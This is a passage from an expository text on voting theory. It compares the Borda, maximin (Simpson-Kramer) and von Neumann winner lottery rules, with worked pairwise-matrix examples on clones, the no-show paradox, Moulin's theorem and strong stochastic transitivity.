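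The other conditions matter because rules other than Borda's can also satisfy the modified condition. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies such rules. Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite electorates by adding a condition that limits how sensitive the rule can be to small changes in preferences.

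This argument explains B's win in the first matrix. On each ballot, the difference in points between A and B is one more than the number of options ranked between them. The 52 voters who prefer A rank it directly above B, which gives A a lead of 52 points. Of the 48 who prefer B, 28 rank both C and D between B and A, which gives B 84 points, and the other 20 rank B directly above A, which gives B 20 more. B therefore finishes 104 − 52 = 52 points ahead of A.

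The weak point is the assumption that the observer knows nothing about the options. This may be sensible when a country is writing its constitution, but anyone who can see the ballot knows something about them. If C and D are almost the same, a voter who ranks both between B and A gives little more evidence of a large gap between B and A than a voter who ranks only one there.

### Irrelevant options and strategic ballots

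With only A and B on the ballot, A wins the first electorate by 52 to 48. If C also runs, A's Borda score stays at 0.52 but B's rises from 0.48 to 0.64, so B wins. Adding C changes the winner even though C loses to both A and B. Maskin would say that C's position on the ballots gives us information about the voters who prefer B. A critic would say that a choice between A and B shouldn't depend on whether C runs.

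A related complaint is that the Borda rule can reject an option that most voters rank first, as it does with A. Borda knew this, and in his memoir he calculated what share of first places guarantees victory. A candidate needs more than two thirds with three candidates, more than three quarters with four, and more than (n − 1)/n with n. When there are as many candidates as voters, only unanimity is enough. Borda thought this might justify a northern nation (presumably Poland) in requiring unanimity to elect its kings.

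The rule also gives voters a reason to lie. A voter who prefers A and fears that B will win can put B last, which lowers B's score without changing A's. In the first electorate, suppose that 27 of the 52 voters with the ranking ABCD submit ACDB instead. B falls from 208 points to 154, C rises to 155, and A wins with 156. If 28 do this, A and C tie, and if all 52 do, C wins with 180 points and these voters get their third choice instead of their second. So the tactic can work, but the voters need to coordinate very precisely.

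Borda reportedly answered complaints about such tactics by saying that his method was only for honest people. That is a weak defence in a contested election. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible winners, any rule that always picks a single winner sometimes lets a voter gain by voting dishonestly, unless one voter dictates the result. The Condorcet rule is still safer in this electorate, because the 48 voters who oppose A already rank it last and cannot lower it further.

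### Clones

The most serious objection concerns clones, which are also a problem for the Copeland rule. Suppose we replace A in the second matrix with six identical copies. Each copy scores 0.50 against the other five and keeps A's original results against B, C and D. There are now nine options, so each has eight rivals.

| Option | Sum of results | Borda score with six copies of A | Borda score with one A |
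|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy of A | 5 × 0.50 + 0.60 + 0.45 + 0.55 = 4.10 | 0.513 | 0.533 |
| B | 6 × 0.40 + 0.70 + 0.95 = 4.05 | 0.506 | 0.683 |
| C | 6 × 0.55 + 0.30 + 0.60 = 4.20 | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| D | 6 × 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.40 = 3.15 | 0.394 | 0.300 |

The Borda winner changes from B to C, although nobody's preferences have changed. With five copies, B and C tie. A never wins, however many copies there are. The copies help C because C beats A, and they hurt B because B loses to A. As the number of copies grows, every option's score approaches its result against A alone.

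Near-copies can help the original much more. Suppose A's supporters in the first matrix nominate two slightly worse versions of A, and every voter ranks them immediately below A. A now beats two more options unanimously, and its Borda score rises to 0.712, while B's falls to 0.608. In the second matrix, 95% of voters prefer B to D, but even D would win if its supporters nominated 24 such near-copies.

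One remedy is to change the distribution of rivals so that a group of copies has the same total weight as a single option. In the example with six copies of A, giving each copy one sixth of A's original weight makes B the winner again. But somebody has to decide which options count as copies, and the matrix alone does not determine this for near-copies. Reward models fitted to human comparisons can be sensitive to copies in the same way.

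## The maximin winner

The maximin rule judges an option by a single entry in its row, the worst one. An option's maximin score is

Maximin(i) = the smallest P(i,j) over all rivals j,

and the option with the highest score wins. In the second matrix, A wins with a score of 0.45, its result against C. Its other results don't affect the score, which would still be 0.45 if A beat B and D unanimously.

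The rule is Condorcet-consistent, and the proof takes two lines:

1. A Condorcet winner gets more than 1/2 against every rival, so its worst result is above 1/2.
2. Every other option loses to the Condorcet winner, so its worst result is below 1/2.

### Where the rule came from

Condorcet proposed the rule for three options, as Brandt and colleagues point out. If the three majorities form a cycle, the rule drops the smallest. In Condorcet's cycle with 60 voters, the smallest majority is A's over B, by 33 to 27. Without it, no option beats B, so B wins. B is also the maximin winner, because its worst result is 27 votes, against 25 for A and 18 for C.

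Condorcet's instructions for four or more options are too vague to follow. Duncan Black tried to reconstruct them in 1958. He suggested first discarding the options with the most defeats, then treating the largest minority as a majority, then the next largest, and so on until some option had a real or supposed majority against every other. Without the first step, this procedure is the maximin rule. Paul Simpson (1969) and Gerald Kramer (1977) arrived at it independently, and many writers call it the Simpson-Kramer rule.

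The maximin rule is also called minimax, because it picks the option whose largest defeat is smallest. *Social Choice Rules Driven by Propositional Logic* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2011) notes that the two are equivalent as long as every voter compares every pair. If voters can leave options tied, the winner can depend on how we measure a defeat. Suppose 30 voters rank three options ACB, 10 rank them CBA, 10 rank them CAB, 12 rank A and C equally above B, and 38 rank B above A and C, which they tie. A beats B by 52 to 48 and C by 30 to 20, so A is the Condorcet winner. But at most 38 voters oppose C in any contest, while 48 oppose A in its contest with B, so a rule that counts only opposing votes picks C. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option avoids the problem. A then gets 0.52 of the vote against B and 0.55 against C, and wins.

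### The nearest option and the strongest challenger

There are two common ways to justify looking only at the worst result. One is that the maximin winner is the option closest to being a Condorcet winner. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, measure closeness by the number of extra voters an option would need, all ranking it first. Among V voters, option i trails its strongest rival by

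V × (1 − 2 × Maximin(i))

votes, and each newcomer reduces the gap by one. With the 100 voters behind the second matrix, A trails C by 10 votes and needs 11 newcomers. B needs 21, C needs 41 and D needs 91.

Peyton Young proposed a similar measure in 1977, which counts the voters we would have to remove to make an option the Condorcet winner. Dodgson's method counts the swaps of neighbouring options on the ballots that would achieve the same result. Both methods require the full ballots and can take a lot of computation, whereas we can find the maximin winner from the pairwise matrix alone.

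The other justification is protection against a strong challenger. Suppose the group picks an option, and then an opponent who knows the matrix nominates whichever rival will get the most votes against it. Picking the maximin winner keeps the challenger's vote as low as possible. In Kramer's model, two parties compete repeatedly, and the challenger is the party out of power, which proposes the policy that will win the most votes against the current one. A group that requires 56% to overturn a decision could pick A in the second matrix and keep it, since no rival gets more than 55% against A. If the group picked B, C or D instead, a challenger could get enough votes to overturn the choice.

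This kind of protection is useful only if somebody actually picks the challenger to do damage. If the rival is drawn at random, the Borda score is the better guide. (If the group can choose by lottery, it can often get a better guarantee than any single option offers.)

### A winner that loses every contest

The maximin rule can pick the Condorcet loser. In the third matrix, A, B and C beat one another in a cycle with 0.65 each, and all three beat D with 0.55. Maximin picks D because its worst score is 0.45, while A, B and C each have a worst score of 0.35.

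| Third matrix | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.517 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.35 | – | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.517 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.35 | – | 0.55 | 0.517 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | – | 0.450 | 0.45 |

D loses to every other option, but it is the maximin winner because its worst defeat is the narrowest. An electorate of 60 voters can produce this matrix if 10 voters hold each of the rankings ABCD, BCAD and CABD, 9 hold each of DABC, DBCA and DCAB, and 1 holds each of ACBD, BACD and CBAD. Of these voters, 33 rank D last.

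If all 60 voters reversed their ballots, D would beat every rival with 0.55 of the vote and win again. The rule therefore picks D as the best option and, based on the reversed ballots, also as the worst. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists this among the standard criticisms of the rule and credits it to Donald Saari.

*Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All* (Darlington, 2016) describes a village of 605 voters electing a mayor. Candidates A, B and C each want to put a new park in a different place, and they beat one another in a cycle, each by about 200 votes. D wants to study the question further, which about half the voters like and the other half can't stand. D loses to each of the others by a single vote. If one voter moved D from last place to first, D would be the Condorcet winner, whereas more than 100 voters would have to change their ballots to make anyone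 else the Condorcet winner. Darlington thinks D should win such elections, but 18 of the 21 voting rules he considers reject D.

D is hard to object to in that village, but a defeat by one vote in 605 is practically a tie. The third matrix is a harder case for Darlington. To make D the Condorcet winner, four voters would have to move it from last place to first, while making A the Condorcet winner would take ten voters moving it above C. But moving D from last to first on one ballot takes three swaps of adjacent options, so D needs 12 swaps in total. A, B and C need only 10 each, so Dodgson's method, which counts swaps, rejects D. Which option is "closest" to being a Condorcet winner therefore depends on whether we count voters or swaps.

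Darlington also argues that many cycles are accidents, caused by careless voting or by who happened to turn out, and that the option needing the least change would probably have won without the accident. This argument works fairly well for 60 voters. If D and A were tied in a larger population, D would get 27 votes or fewer in about 26% of random samples of 60 voters. If A and C were tied, A would get 21 or fewer in only about 1.4% of samples. With 6,000 voters in the same proportions, chance could not plausibly explain either defeat, but the maximin rule would still pick D.

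In 2017, the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a website for private elections and polls, made maximin its default rule. According to *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (Darlington 2018), the site's creator, Andrew Myers, gave an earlier version of that paper as the main reason.

Markus Schulze's method repairs the flaw by counting indirect wins. In the third matrix, A loses to C directly, but A beats B and B beats C, both with 0.65, which offsets the defeat. The same holds for B and C, so all three tie. D has no such chain because it beats no other option. Schulze cites simulations in which the method agreed with the maximin rule almost 99% of the time. A simpler repair is to apply the maximin rule only within the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it, here A, B and C. Holliday and Pacuit show that under both repairs, when there are four or more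 options, a winner can lose because additional voters rank it first. This never happens under the plain maximin rule.

### Exact copies and cycles of clones

Adding exact copies of an option cannot change the maximin result, except that a winner ties with its own copies. Suppose we copy A in the second matrix. B's row gains a second 0.40 and C's a second 0.55, so their worst results stay the same. A's row gains a 0.50 against its copy, which is better than its existing worst result. If A had been a Condorcet winner, its score would fall to 0.50, but every other option would still score lower.

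Adding slightly worse versions of an option A doesn't help A either. If every voter ranks them immediately below A, then A beats them unanimously and its worst result stays the same. Under Borda, adding either copies or near-copies can change the winner.

Clones that beat one another in a cycle are a bigger problem. Suppose three versions of A replace it in the second matrix and stay next to each other on every ballot. A third of the voters rank them 1–2–3, a third 2–3–1 and a third 3–1–2, with the same split among supporters of every other option. Each version then gets only 0.33 against one of the others, which is below B's score of 0.40, so B wins even though voters compare each version with B exactly as they compared A with B. This happens only if the clones beat one another more heavily than A beats B. Near-copies that people can barely tell apart would score close to 0.50 against one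 another, and one of them would still win.

The third matrix has the same problem. In the electorate of 60, no voter ranks D between two of the others, so A, B and C are clones. If only A and D run, A wins by 33 to 27. If B also runs, A beats both B and D. But if C runs too, C beats A, which completes the cycle, and D wins.

Holliday and Pacuit nevertheless prove that the maximin rule is "immune to spoilers". Their condition covers only newcomers that the current winner beats. Such a newcomer can't make the current winner lose without winning itself, because it can neither worsen the winner's largest defeat nor improve anyone else's worst result. The condition doesn't cover C, because C beats A.

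### Three options and the no-show paradox

A rule suffers from the no-show paradox if a voter can sometimes get a better result by not voting. The Borda rule never does, because a ballot gives more points to the options that the voter prefers. The maximin rule also avoids the paradox when there are three options and a fixed order for breaking ties. A new ballot worsens the last choice's margin against both rivals by one vote. It worsens the second choice's margin only against the first choice, also by one vote, so the last choice can't overtake the second. The first choice's margins both improve, so if it was already winning, it still wins.

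Brandt and colleagues prove that, for three options, a Condorcet-consistent rule must always pick a maximin winner if it avoids the no-show paradox and gives the same result when we duplicate the whole electorate. Condorcet's example with 60 voters, in which B is the maximin winner, shows why alternatives to maximin fail.

1. Suppose the rule picks C, and seven more voters arrive with the ranking CBA. B now beats A by 34 to 33 and C by 42 to 25, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must pick B. The seven would have kept their favourite by staying home.
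2. Suppose instead that the rule picks A, and eight more voters arrive with the ranking CAB. There is still a cycle: A beats B by 41 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 26, and C beats A by 43 to 25. The argument from step 1 now rules out both C and A. If the rule picked C, 15 more CBA voters would make B the Condorcet winner, and if it picked A, 17 more ACB voters would make C the Condorcet winner. So the rule must pick B, which the eight voters rank last. They would have done better to stay home and accept A.

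Only B remains. The theorem allows any way of breaking ties among maximin winners that satisfies these conditions. Continuity means that a large enough electorate outweighs any fixed group of extra voters. Adding it rules out such tie-breaking and leaves only the maximin rule.

Holliday and Pacuit reach a similar conclusion without assuming Condorcet consistency. They start from May's conditions for majority rule between two options and add two more. First, adding voters who rank a winner first should not make it lose. Second, if A is the only winner without B, and A beats B head to head, then adding B should not make A lose unless B wins. Two further technical conditions require a winner to still win if every voter is duplicated, or if one voter is added for every possible ranking. With three options, any rule that meets all these conditions must choose among the maximin winners.

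The Borda rule meets every condition except the one about newcomers. Supporters of Borda can use Maskin's argument to reject that condition, so the theorem won't settle the dispute with them. It is more useful against other Condorcet-consistent rules, such as Black's, under which gaining supporters can hurt an option. Many of the others, including Dodgson's, Kemeny's and Schulze's, agree with maximin when there are three options.

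Neither characterisation extends to four options as it stands. Maximin still satisfies all of Holliday and Pacuit's conditions, but they leave open whether only maximin and its tie-breaking variants do. They prove that any rule that meets slightly stronger conditions, and whose result depends only on who beats whom and on the order of the margins by size, picks a Condorcet loser in some election with four options. A critic who objects to D's victory in the third matrix must therefore give up one of the conditions.

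### Moulin's theorem

The maximin rule is no longer immune to the no-show paradox once there is a fourth option. Suppose there are eight voters. One ranks the options BADC, three rank them ADCB, two DCBA and two CBAD. A's worst contest is against B, where it gets three votes. In their worst contests, C and D get two votes each and B gets one, so A wins.

Now two more voters arrive with the ranking BACD. A still has three votes against B, but now out of ten. C's worst result had been two votes against D, and the new ballots raise that to four. C also has four votes against A, so its worst result is now 4 out of 10, and it wins. By voting, the newcomers have changed the winner from A, their second choice, to C, their third. Their ballots made A's worst defeat larger and C's smaller, which could not happen with three options because C would then have been last on their ballots.

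Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four options and at least 25 voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule that picks a single winner will sometimes reward a voter for staying home. For nearly thirty years nobody knew the smallest number of voters that made this unavoidable. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, found it by turning the question into a large logical formula. For each possible table of margins among four options, four true-or-false variables recorded which option won. Clauses in the formula required the rule to pick the Condorcet winner whenever there was one and never to reward a voter for staying home. A program then searched for values of the variables that satisfied every clause.

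For 11 voters it found a rule, in the form of a table with 1,204,215 entries, that picks a maximin winner in 99.8% of them. No such rule exists for 12 voters, and the researchers turned a small contradictory part of the formula into a proof short enough to check by hand. They also found exact limits for narrower families of rules and for rules that can return several tied winners.

| Condorcet-consistent rules with four options | Can avoid the paradox up to | Always suffer from it from |
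|---|---|---|
| Any rule with a single winner | 11 voters | 12 voters |
| Maximin, with any way of breaking ties | 6 voters | 7 voters |
| Kemeny's rule, with any way of breaking ties | 3 voters | 4 voters |
| Tied winners allowed, voters judge by the best of them | 16 voters | 17 voters |
| Tied winners allowed, voters judge by the worst of them | 13 voters | 14 voters |

A committee of seven choosing among four options can therefore encounter the paradox under maximin, though not under the specially built rule. To exploit it, a member would have to know quite precisely how the others would vote. In the example with eight voters, a single newcomer would only create a tie between A and C, and C wins outright only if both newcomers join.

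## Maximin with lotteries

In the second matrix, the maximin rule picks A, and a challenger who knows this can nominate C and get 55% of the vote. Suppose instead that the group draws its choice at random with publicly known probabilities, and the challenger must nominate a rival before the draw. No single rival beats everything the group might pick. If the group chooses the probabilities well, it can always hold the challenger to at most half the vote on average.

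### A game between two players

We can find these probabilities by treating the matrix as a game. Two players each name an option without seeing the other's choice, and a judge compares them. If the players name i and j, the first player wins with probability P(i,j). If they name the same option, a coin toss decides, so P(i,i) = 1/2. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. When three options form a cycle, the game resembles rock-paper-scissors, where any predictable choice loses.

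A lottery gives each option i a probability p(i). Its expected result against a rival j is the sum of p(i) × P(i,j) over all options i. The von Neumann winner is the lottery whose worst expected result is best, and a linear program finds it:

maximise v, subject to

- [the sum of p(i) × P(i,j) over all i] ≥ v for every option j,
- p(i) ≥ 0 for every option i, and all the p(i) sum to 1.

It is enough to compare a lottery with single options, because its result against another lottery is an average of its results against the options in that lottery. Computers solve the resulting linear program quickly.

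The best result the first player can guarantee, v, is always exactly 1/2. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that v is also the lowest result to which the second player can hold the first. The game is the same for both players, so the second player's best guarantee is also v, which holds the first to 1 − v. Thus v = 1 − v, so v = 1/2. Every matrix therefore has a von Neumann winner, with or without cycles.

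If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it probability 1. Putting any probability on other options would lower the lottery's expected result against the Condorcet winner below 1/2, because they all lose to it. Without a Condorcet winner, there can be several von Neumann winners, but only with unusual ties. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) reports that if the number of voters is odd and their rankings are strict, there is always exactly one von Neumann winner, and it gives positive probability to an odd number of options.

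### The second and third matrices

We can find the lottery for the second matrix by hand. D loses to everything, so we start with A, B and C. To break even against A, the lottery's losses when it picks B must cancel its gains when it picks C. B loses to A by a margin of 0.10 and C beats A by 0.05, so C needs twice the probability of B. Similarly, A beats B by 0.10 and C loses to B by 0.20, so A needs twice the probability of C for the lottery to break even against B. The probabilities are therefore 4/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 2/7 for C.

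| Second matrix | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| A 4/7, B 1/7, C 2/7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The result against C, for example, is (4 × 0.45 + 1 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.50) / 7 = 0.50. The lottery ties with A, B and C and beats D. No other lottery does as well, because any lottery that included D would lose to this one, and this is the only lottery over A, B and C that ties with all three.

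The deterministic maximin rule solves the same problem but requires a single option to have probability 1. In the second matrix, this restriction lowers the maximin value by 0.05. In the third matrix, it also changes which options can win. The maximin rule picks D there, while the von Neumann winner gives A, B and C a third each and D nothing. The heavy defeats in the cycle among A, B and C cancel out, so the lottery ties with each of them and gets 0.55 against D.

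The guarantee holds only before the draw. If the challenger can wait to see which option the group has drawn, the best reply in the second matrix gets 55% against A, 60% against B and 70% against C. That averages 60% over the lottery, compared with 55% if the group had simply picked A. In the third matrix, a late challenger gets 65% against the lottery and only 55% against D. The deterministic rule therefore better protects a committee that can reopen its decision after the draw. The lottery suits cases where the challenger has to commit before the draw, or where no challenger will come and the even odds serve as a standard of fairness.

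### Names for the lottery

Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965. Fishburn proposed it independently in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (1984) and studied it in much more detail. His term, "maximal lottery", is still the usual one in voting theory. Economists, political scientists, mathematicians and computer scientists have since rediscovered the lottery or close variants of it. In France it is called *scrutin de Condorcet randomisé*, and Dudík and colleagues introduced the name "von Neumann winner" in 2015.

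The most confusing name is "Minimax Winner", which Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) use in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They define it as a lottery and correctly equate it with the von Neumann winner, but they credit it to Simpson and Kramer as well as to Kreweras and Fishburn. The Simpson-Kramer rule, also called minimax, picks a single option. In the third matrix it picks D, the only option to which the "Minimax Winner" lottery gives zero probability.

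The same paper defines the "Copeland winner" as the option with the largest row sum. In its example, every contest is unanimous or tied, so the row sums put options in the same order as wins minus losses. In general, though, the largest row sum belongs to the Borda winner. (Work on language models uses the voting theorists' name too: *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that some training methods approximate this lottery.)

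"Maximal lottery" is also ambiguous about how the game is scored. Kreweras's version counts only who wins each contest, so every win is worth the same. Fishburn allowed a family of versions, including Kreweras's and the one above, which uses the margins. For the second matrix, counting only wins gives A, B and C a probability of one third each.

Counting only wins can give a very different lottery from using margins. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker describe 100 voters, of whom 49 rank three options CAB, 48 rank them ABC and 3 rank them BCA. A beats B by 97 to 3, B beats C by 51 to 49, and C beats A by 52 to 48. Counting only wins gives B a one-in-three chance, although 97 voters prefer A to B. Using margins gives A a chance of 0.02, B 0.04 and C 0.94. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker also prove that only the margin version is always efficient, meaning that no other lottery would be better for some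 voters and worse for none, whatever utilities lie behind their rankings.

### Merged groups and clones

The Borda rule behaves well when groups merge, and the maximin rule handles exact copies well. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, show that a rule can have both virtues if it may use lotteries. They impose two main conditions:

- Merging: if two separate groups choose the same lottery, the merged group can choose it too.
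- Clones: if several options are next to each other on every ballot, adding or removing some of them does not change the probabilities of the other options. The clones divide their joint probability in the same proportions as if they had run alone.

The von Neumann winner meets the merging condition because the merged group's matrix is a weighted average of the two groups' matrices. A lottery that gets at least half against every rival in both groups also gets at least half in the average.

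The third matrix illustrates the condition on clones. In its electorate of 60, A, B and C are clones and each beats D, so they share all the probability, and the cycle among them splits it equally. If A in the second matrix is replaced by three versions that beat one another in an even cycle, each version gets 4/21, while B and C keep their 1/7 and 2/7. Under the maximin rule, such a cycle could make B the winner.

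Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove that no other rule satisfies both conditions, given a few background requirements. Two of these are that the probabilities can jump only at a tie and that the rule almost always returns a single lottery. No rule without lotteries satisfies both conditions. The Borda rule fails the condition on clones. Random dictatorship, which elects the first choice of a randomly drawn ballot, fails only the part of that condition about how clones divide their probability.

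The theorem offers one way to settle the dispute between Borda and Condorcet, since the lottery elects a Condorcet winner and, apart from rare ties, also satisfies the condition that Young's case for Borda relies on. But it satisfies the condition partly by making it apply less often. The earlier example against Condorcet-consistent rules merged the 100 voters behind the second matrix with 50 others among whom A was the Condorcet winner. The lottery gives A a 4/7 chance in the first group and certainty in the second, so A is the most likely winner in both. Because these are different lotteries, the condition doesn't apply, and C wins for certain in the merged group.

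The way lotteries avoid the no-show paradox is more satisfying. Suppose the group chooses lottery p if a certain voter abstains and lottery q if that voter votes.

1. Among the other voters, p does at least as well against q as q does against p.
2. Once the voter joins, q does at least as well as p.
3. Only one ballot has been added, so that ballot cannot favour p over q.

If we draw one option from each lottery, the voter is therefore at least as likely to prefer the draw from q as the draw from p. Moulin's theorem does not apply, because it concerns rules that name a single winner. The argument assumes that voters compare lotteries this way. A voter who cares about expected utility could still regret taking part.

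### Leaving the choice to chance

Many people will object to drawing the winner of an election at random. The economist Roger Myerson, following the political scientist William Riker, argued that an outcome that depends on a random device cannot be a pure expression of the voters' will. Rivest and Shen (2010), in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, answer that the lottery reflects voters' preferences better than a deterministic rule does. They let two voting systems pick winners from the same ballots and count how many voters prefer each system's winner. No system can beat the lottery on average, whereas any deterministic rule loses to some other rule whenever there is a cycle.

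This argument is weaker than it sounds, because every option in the lottery ties with the lottery. In the second matrix, for example, a rule that always picks A ties with it. Rivest and Shen simulated 10,000 elections with five candidates and 100 voters, all placed at random on a sphere. The maximin winner was one of the lottery's options in 99.15% of the elections, and the lottery's total advantage over the maximin rule was 174 votes, or less than 0.02 votes per election. The lottery's treatment of clones and its fairness among options in a cycle are therefore better reasons to use it.

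A second reply is that the lottery involves little randomness. In simulations by Brandl, Brandt and Stricker with 501 voters, it picked one option with certainty in 75% of elections with five options. With 21 options, it gave fewer than three of them a chance of winning, on average. Dudík and colleagues computed the lottery for more than a million preference matrices from web-search data, and it never gave more than five options a chance.

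Societies also accept chance as a way to break ties. In 2009, two candidates for the council of Cave Creek, Arizona, drew cards for a tied seat. Rivest and Shen regard a cycle as a more general kind of tie. Voters may not agree, since the lottery can elect a candidate who lost to another by 70 to 30.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig concede that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election. They recommend it for small, recurring decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch, because the results even out over time. The probabilities can also be used without a random draw, as shares of something divisible. In the second matrix, for example, a radio station could give A four sevenths of its airtime.

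The arithmetic assumes that people judge a mixture by averaging their judgements of its parts. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2020), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, question this with an example about self-driving cars. One driving policy aims at comfort and another at speed, and 60% of people prefer the comfortable one. If people averaged, an even mixture of the two would get only 45% against the comfortable policy. But in the example, which they base on a user study, a majority prefers the mixture to either policy, perhaps because it is acceptable on both comfort and speed. This objection matters most when people experience the mixture itself, unlike in an election with one draw, where they experience only the winner.

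Extra support can also lower an option's probability. Fifteen of the 100 voters in the second matrix rank the options ACBD. If they move B above C, the share of voters who prefer B to C rises from 0.70 to 0.85, and no other contest changes. B's probability then falls from 1/7 to 1/10, while A's rises from 4/7 to 7/10. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin of the contest between the other two, so B's larger margin over C raises A's probability and lowers B's.

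The 15 voters, who rank A first, therefore gain by misreporting their preferences. Even one of them would gain a little by misreporting alone. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker prove that under the margin version someone can gain this way whenever every possible ranking appears on some ballot and no option is even a weak Condorcet winner. They also find that no single voter can gain by lying when there is a Condorcet winner, if voters compare lotteries as in the no-show argument.

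### The size of a Condorcet winner's wins

Margins affect the probabilities when there is a cycle, but not when there is a Condorcet winner. In the first matrix, the lottery picks A with certainty because A beats each of the other three options by 0.52 to 0.48. B's wide wins over C and D don't change this. Anyone who thinks B should win that election can object to the lottery for the same reason as to the Condorcet rule.

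Even with two options, some people would want the probabilities to follow the votes, so that an option with 52% of the vote wins 52% of the time. Random dictatorship does this, as do the rules that Sprumont (2025) studies in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*. The von Neumann winner instead gives the majority's option probability 1. Fishburn and Gehrlein (1977) compared majority rule with the proportional lottery and found that each has attractive properties the other lacks. According to Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, majority rule did better on expected voter satisfaction. Proportional chances protect minorities better over many decisions, but they give a terrible option with 2% support a 2% chance of winning.

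*thoughts on voting methods*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a sharper version of the complaint. It describes a hypothetical election with three parties, A, B and C, that would each plunder everyone else, and a fourth candidate, D, who would plunder everybody. As a numerical illustration, suppose there are three voters. A, B and C are each worth 10 to a different voter and 0 to the other two, and D is worth 1 to everyone. D beats each of the others by two votes to one, so the lottery picks D for certain. But an even draw among A, B and C would have an expected value of 3.3 for every voter, so all three would prefer it to D.

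The lottery misses this because the game measures how often a voter prefers one drawn option to another, not how strongly. As before, the matrix cannot show the strength of those preferences. If D were worth 9 to everyone, the ballots would be the same, but D would be much better than the draw. A comment under the post suggests having the players name whole lotteries and the voters compare those, but the voters would then have to report how strongly they feel as well as how they rank the options.

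## When the rules must agree and when they can part

With two options, the rules must agree. Each option's row of the matrix has a single entry, which is both its average result and its worst, so the option with more than half the votes wins under every rule.

If there are three or more options and one is a Condorcet winner, the maximin and Copeland rules both pick it, and it is also the von Neumann winner. Only the Borda rule can pick a different option.

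If there is no Condorcet winner, the other rules can also disagree. Suppose A beats B with 0.52, B beats C with 0.54 and C beats A with 0.70. B is the maximin winner because its only defeat, at 0.48, is the narrowest. C is the Borda winner, with an average of 0.58 against B's 0.51. The von Neumann lottery picks B with probability 10/13, A with 2/13 and C with 1/13. In a three-option cycle like this, the maximin winner's Borda score is never below 1/2, because it wins by at least as much as it loses. This guarantee doesn't hold with four options. In the third matrix, the maximin winner D has the lowest Borda score.

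### Strong stochastic transitivity

The best-known condition that brings Borda into line is strong stochastic transitivity. It says that if i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k at least as strongly as the stronger of those two wins:

P(i,k) ≥ the larger of P(i,j) and P(j,k), whenever both are at least 1/2.

Suppose that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A beats C with a probability at least as high as the larger of the other two. For example, if A beats B with probability 0.60 and B beats C with probability 0.70, A must beat C with probability at least 0.70. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026) prove in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* that under this condition a Condorcet winner is also a Borda winner.

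1. If B beats X or ties with it, then A beats B and B does no worse than even against X, so the condition gives P(A,X) ≥ P(B,X).
2. If B loses to X, then P(B,X) is below 1/2. P(A,X) is above 1/2, because A beats everyone.
3. A therefore does at least as well as B against every third option. In their own contest, A gets more than half and B less than half, so A has the higher total.

The proof uses only one part of the condition, that no option beats X by more than A does. It also works however we weight the rivals. A has the highest average whether most rivals are strong or weak, so the earlier worry about the choice of rivals does not arise.

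The Bradley-Terry model satisfies the condition. If i beats j and j beats k, their scores fall in that order, so the gap between i and k is the sum of the other two gaps, and a larger gap means a higher probability of winning. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* that the same holds for any model in which the probability is a non-decreasing function of a score difference, including Thurstone's, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one.

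The condition also covers matrices that no such model can produce. Shah and colleagues give an example with four cars, numbered from most to least comfortable, whose fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. Buyers always choose a car that is more economical by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise tend to choose the more comfortable one. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 always beats car 4. If each car had one score, cars 1 and 2 would be further apart than cars 3 and 4, because 6/8 is more than 5/8. Cars 1 and 3 would then be further apart than cars 2 and 4, so car 1 would have to beat car 3 more often than car 2 beats car 4, but 7/8 is less than 1. Strong stochastic transitivity still holds, and car 1 wins under every rule.

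Shah and colleagues cite several experiments that support strong stochastic transitivity, including one from 1997 that rejected all the one-score models it tested but found that this condition "usually survives scrutiny". The condition is much less safe to assume for a crowd. A voter with a consistent ranking satisfies it, since every entry in that voter's matrix is 0 or 1. But the first matrix combines 100 such voters and violates it, because A beats B with 0.52 and B beats C with 0.80, while A beats C with only 0.52.

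The rules can also agree when the condition fails. In the earlier snack data, KitKat scored 0.84 against M&M's, so the condition requires it to score at least 0.84 against Fruit Snacks, but it scored only 0.61. KitKat still wins under every rule if we compare only these three snacks. The rules disagree about second place, because M&M's beat Fruit Snacks head to head but have a lower average, 0.370 against 0.405.

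### Transitive majorities are not enough

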